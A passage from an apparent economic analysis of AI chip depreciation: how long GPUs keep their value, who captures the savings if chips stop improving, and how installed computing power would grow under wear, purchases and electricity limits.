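In the same month, Amazon shortened the period over which it depreciates its servers and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute its change to faster progress in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation for 2025. Meta's change reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

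In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Another critic, quoted by Fortune (2025), put the economic life of a GPU at one or two years because Nvidia now releases new chips annually. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*). In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing them off, and that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

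The companies look right that the chips last, but the critics have a point that the chips' earnings fall quickly. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third, and will earn about $12,000 a year after that. Spreading its $40,000 cost evenly over six years means an expense of $6,667 a year, which overstates early profits and understates later ones.

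The period over which a company depreciates its servers doesn't change what it paid for them. Cotra's saving depends on chips losing value more slowly. Amazon doubled its assumed server life from three years to six while chips were improving quickly, so that change is not evidence that the saving has already happened.

### Who would keep the saving

A buyer will pay more for a chip that holds its value. In the first example, the chip cost its owner $14,100 a year. If its work is worth that much, a buyer would pay up to $30,000 while chips are improving and up to $70,500 once they stop improving ($14,100 ÷ 0.20). A seller who could charge the higher price would take the whole saving. FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price would then fall by more than half, even though the chip performed the same.

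During a shortage like that of 2026, sellers could probably capture most of the gain from longer use at first by raising prices. This would become harder over time, because competitors could catch up with a design that no longer improved, and chips already sold would keep competing with new ones. If the price rose 1.5-fold, buyers would still get about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, counting the costs of electricity and space.

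Chip makers would also lose sales, because owners would replace only broken chips if no better ones were available. Today an owner who is short of electricity may replace chips that still work. According to figures Goedecke cites, a B100 uses twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work, so replacing A100s with B100s gives 2.5 times as much computing from the same power supply.

The loss would be largest if data centres also stopped expanding. Suppose the number of chips in use grows by 50 per cent a year, a rate Zeoli uses to model the current boom, and 10 per cent wear out each year. Purchases then equal 40 per cent of the chips in use at the end of the year. If the total stopped growing, owners would need to replace only the 10 per cent that wear out, so sales would fall by three-quarters. Makers with idle factories would probably cut prices, but some might later leave the market,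 and the rest would have to recover their fixed costs from fewer chips.

### More computing from the same chips

Total computing power could keep growing for years after chips stopped improving, because new purchases would add to chips that still worked:

next year's total = this year's total × (1 − wear) + purchases

The growth rate is purchases divided by the current total, minus the fraction of chips that wear out. If purchases stay constant, growth slows as the total rises, and it stops when purchases only replace the chips that wear out. The table continues the example above. In the last column, purchases grow by 3 per cent a year, roughly as an economy might.

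| Years after chips stop improving | Total with constant purchases | Total with purchases growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

With constant purchases, growth slows from 30 per cent in the first year to about 4 per cent in the tenth, and the total levels off at four times its starting level. If purchases grow by 3 per cent a year, the total eventually grows at the same rate. If wear were 5 per cent a year instead of 10, the total with constant purchases would level off at 7.3 times its starting level.

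Computing power has been growing faster than the number of chips, which raises the limit. The amount of computing power sold grew about 3.8-fold a year from early 2023 to late 2025. If the installed total had grown at that pace, and purchases then stayed constant while 10 per cent of the total wore out each year, it would eventually reach 7.6 times its level when purchases stopped growing.

This growth would matter for AI, but it isn't a separate gain in performance per dollar. A fixed yearly budget supports more chips partly because each one keeps its value, and the user cost already measures that saving. Multiplying this growth by the gain from a lower user cost would count the saving twice.

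Limited electricity supply could stop the number of installed chips from growing before wear does. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, reports that AWS installs an AI chip every 14 seconds, which is about 2.25 million a year. If AWS kept up that rate and 10 per cent of its chips wore out each year, the total would level off at 22.5 million. If each chip used as much power as Nvidia's B300, the chips alone would need about 32 gigawatts. By comparison, CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts in operation in August 2026.
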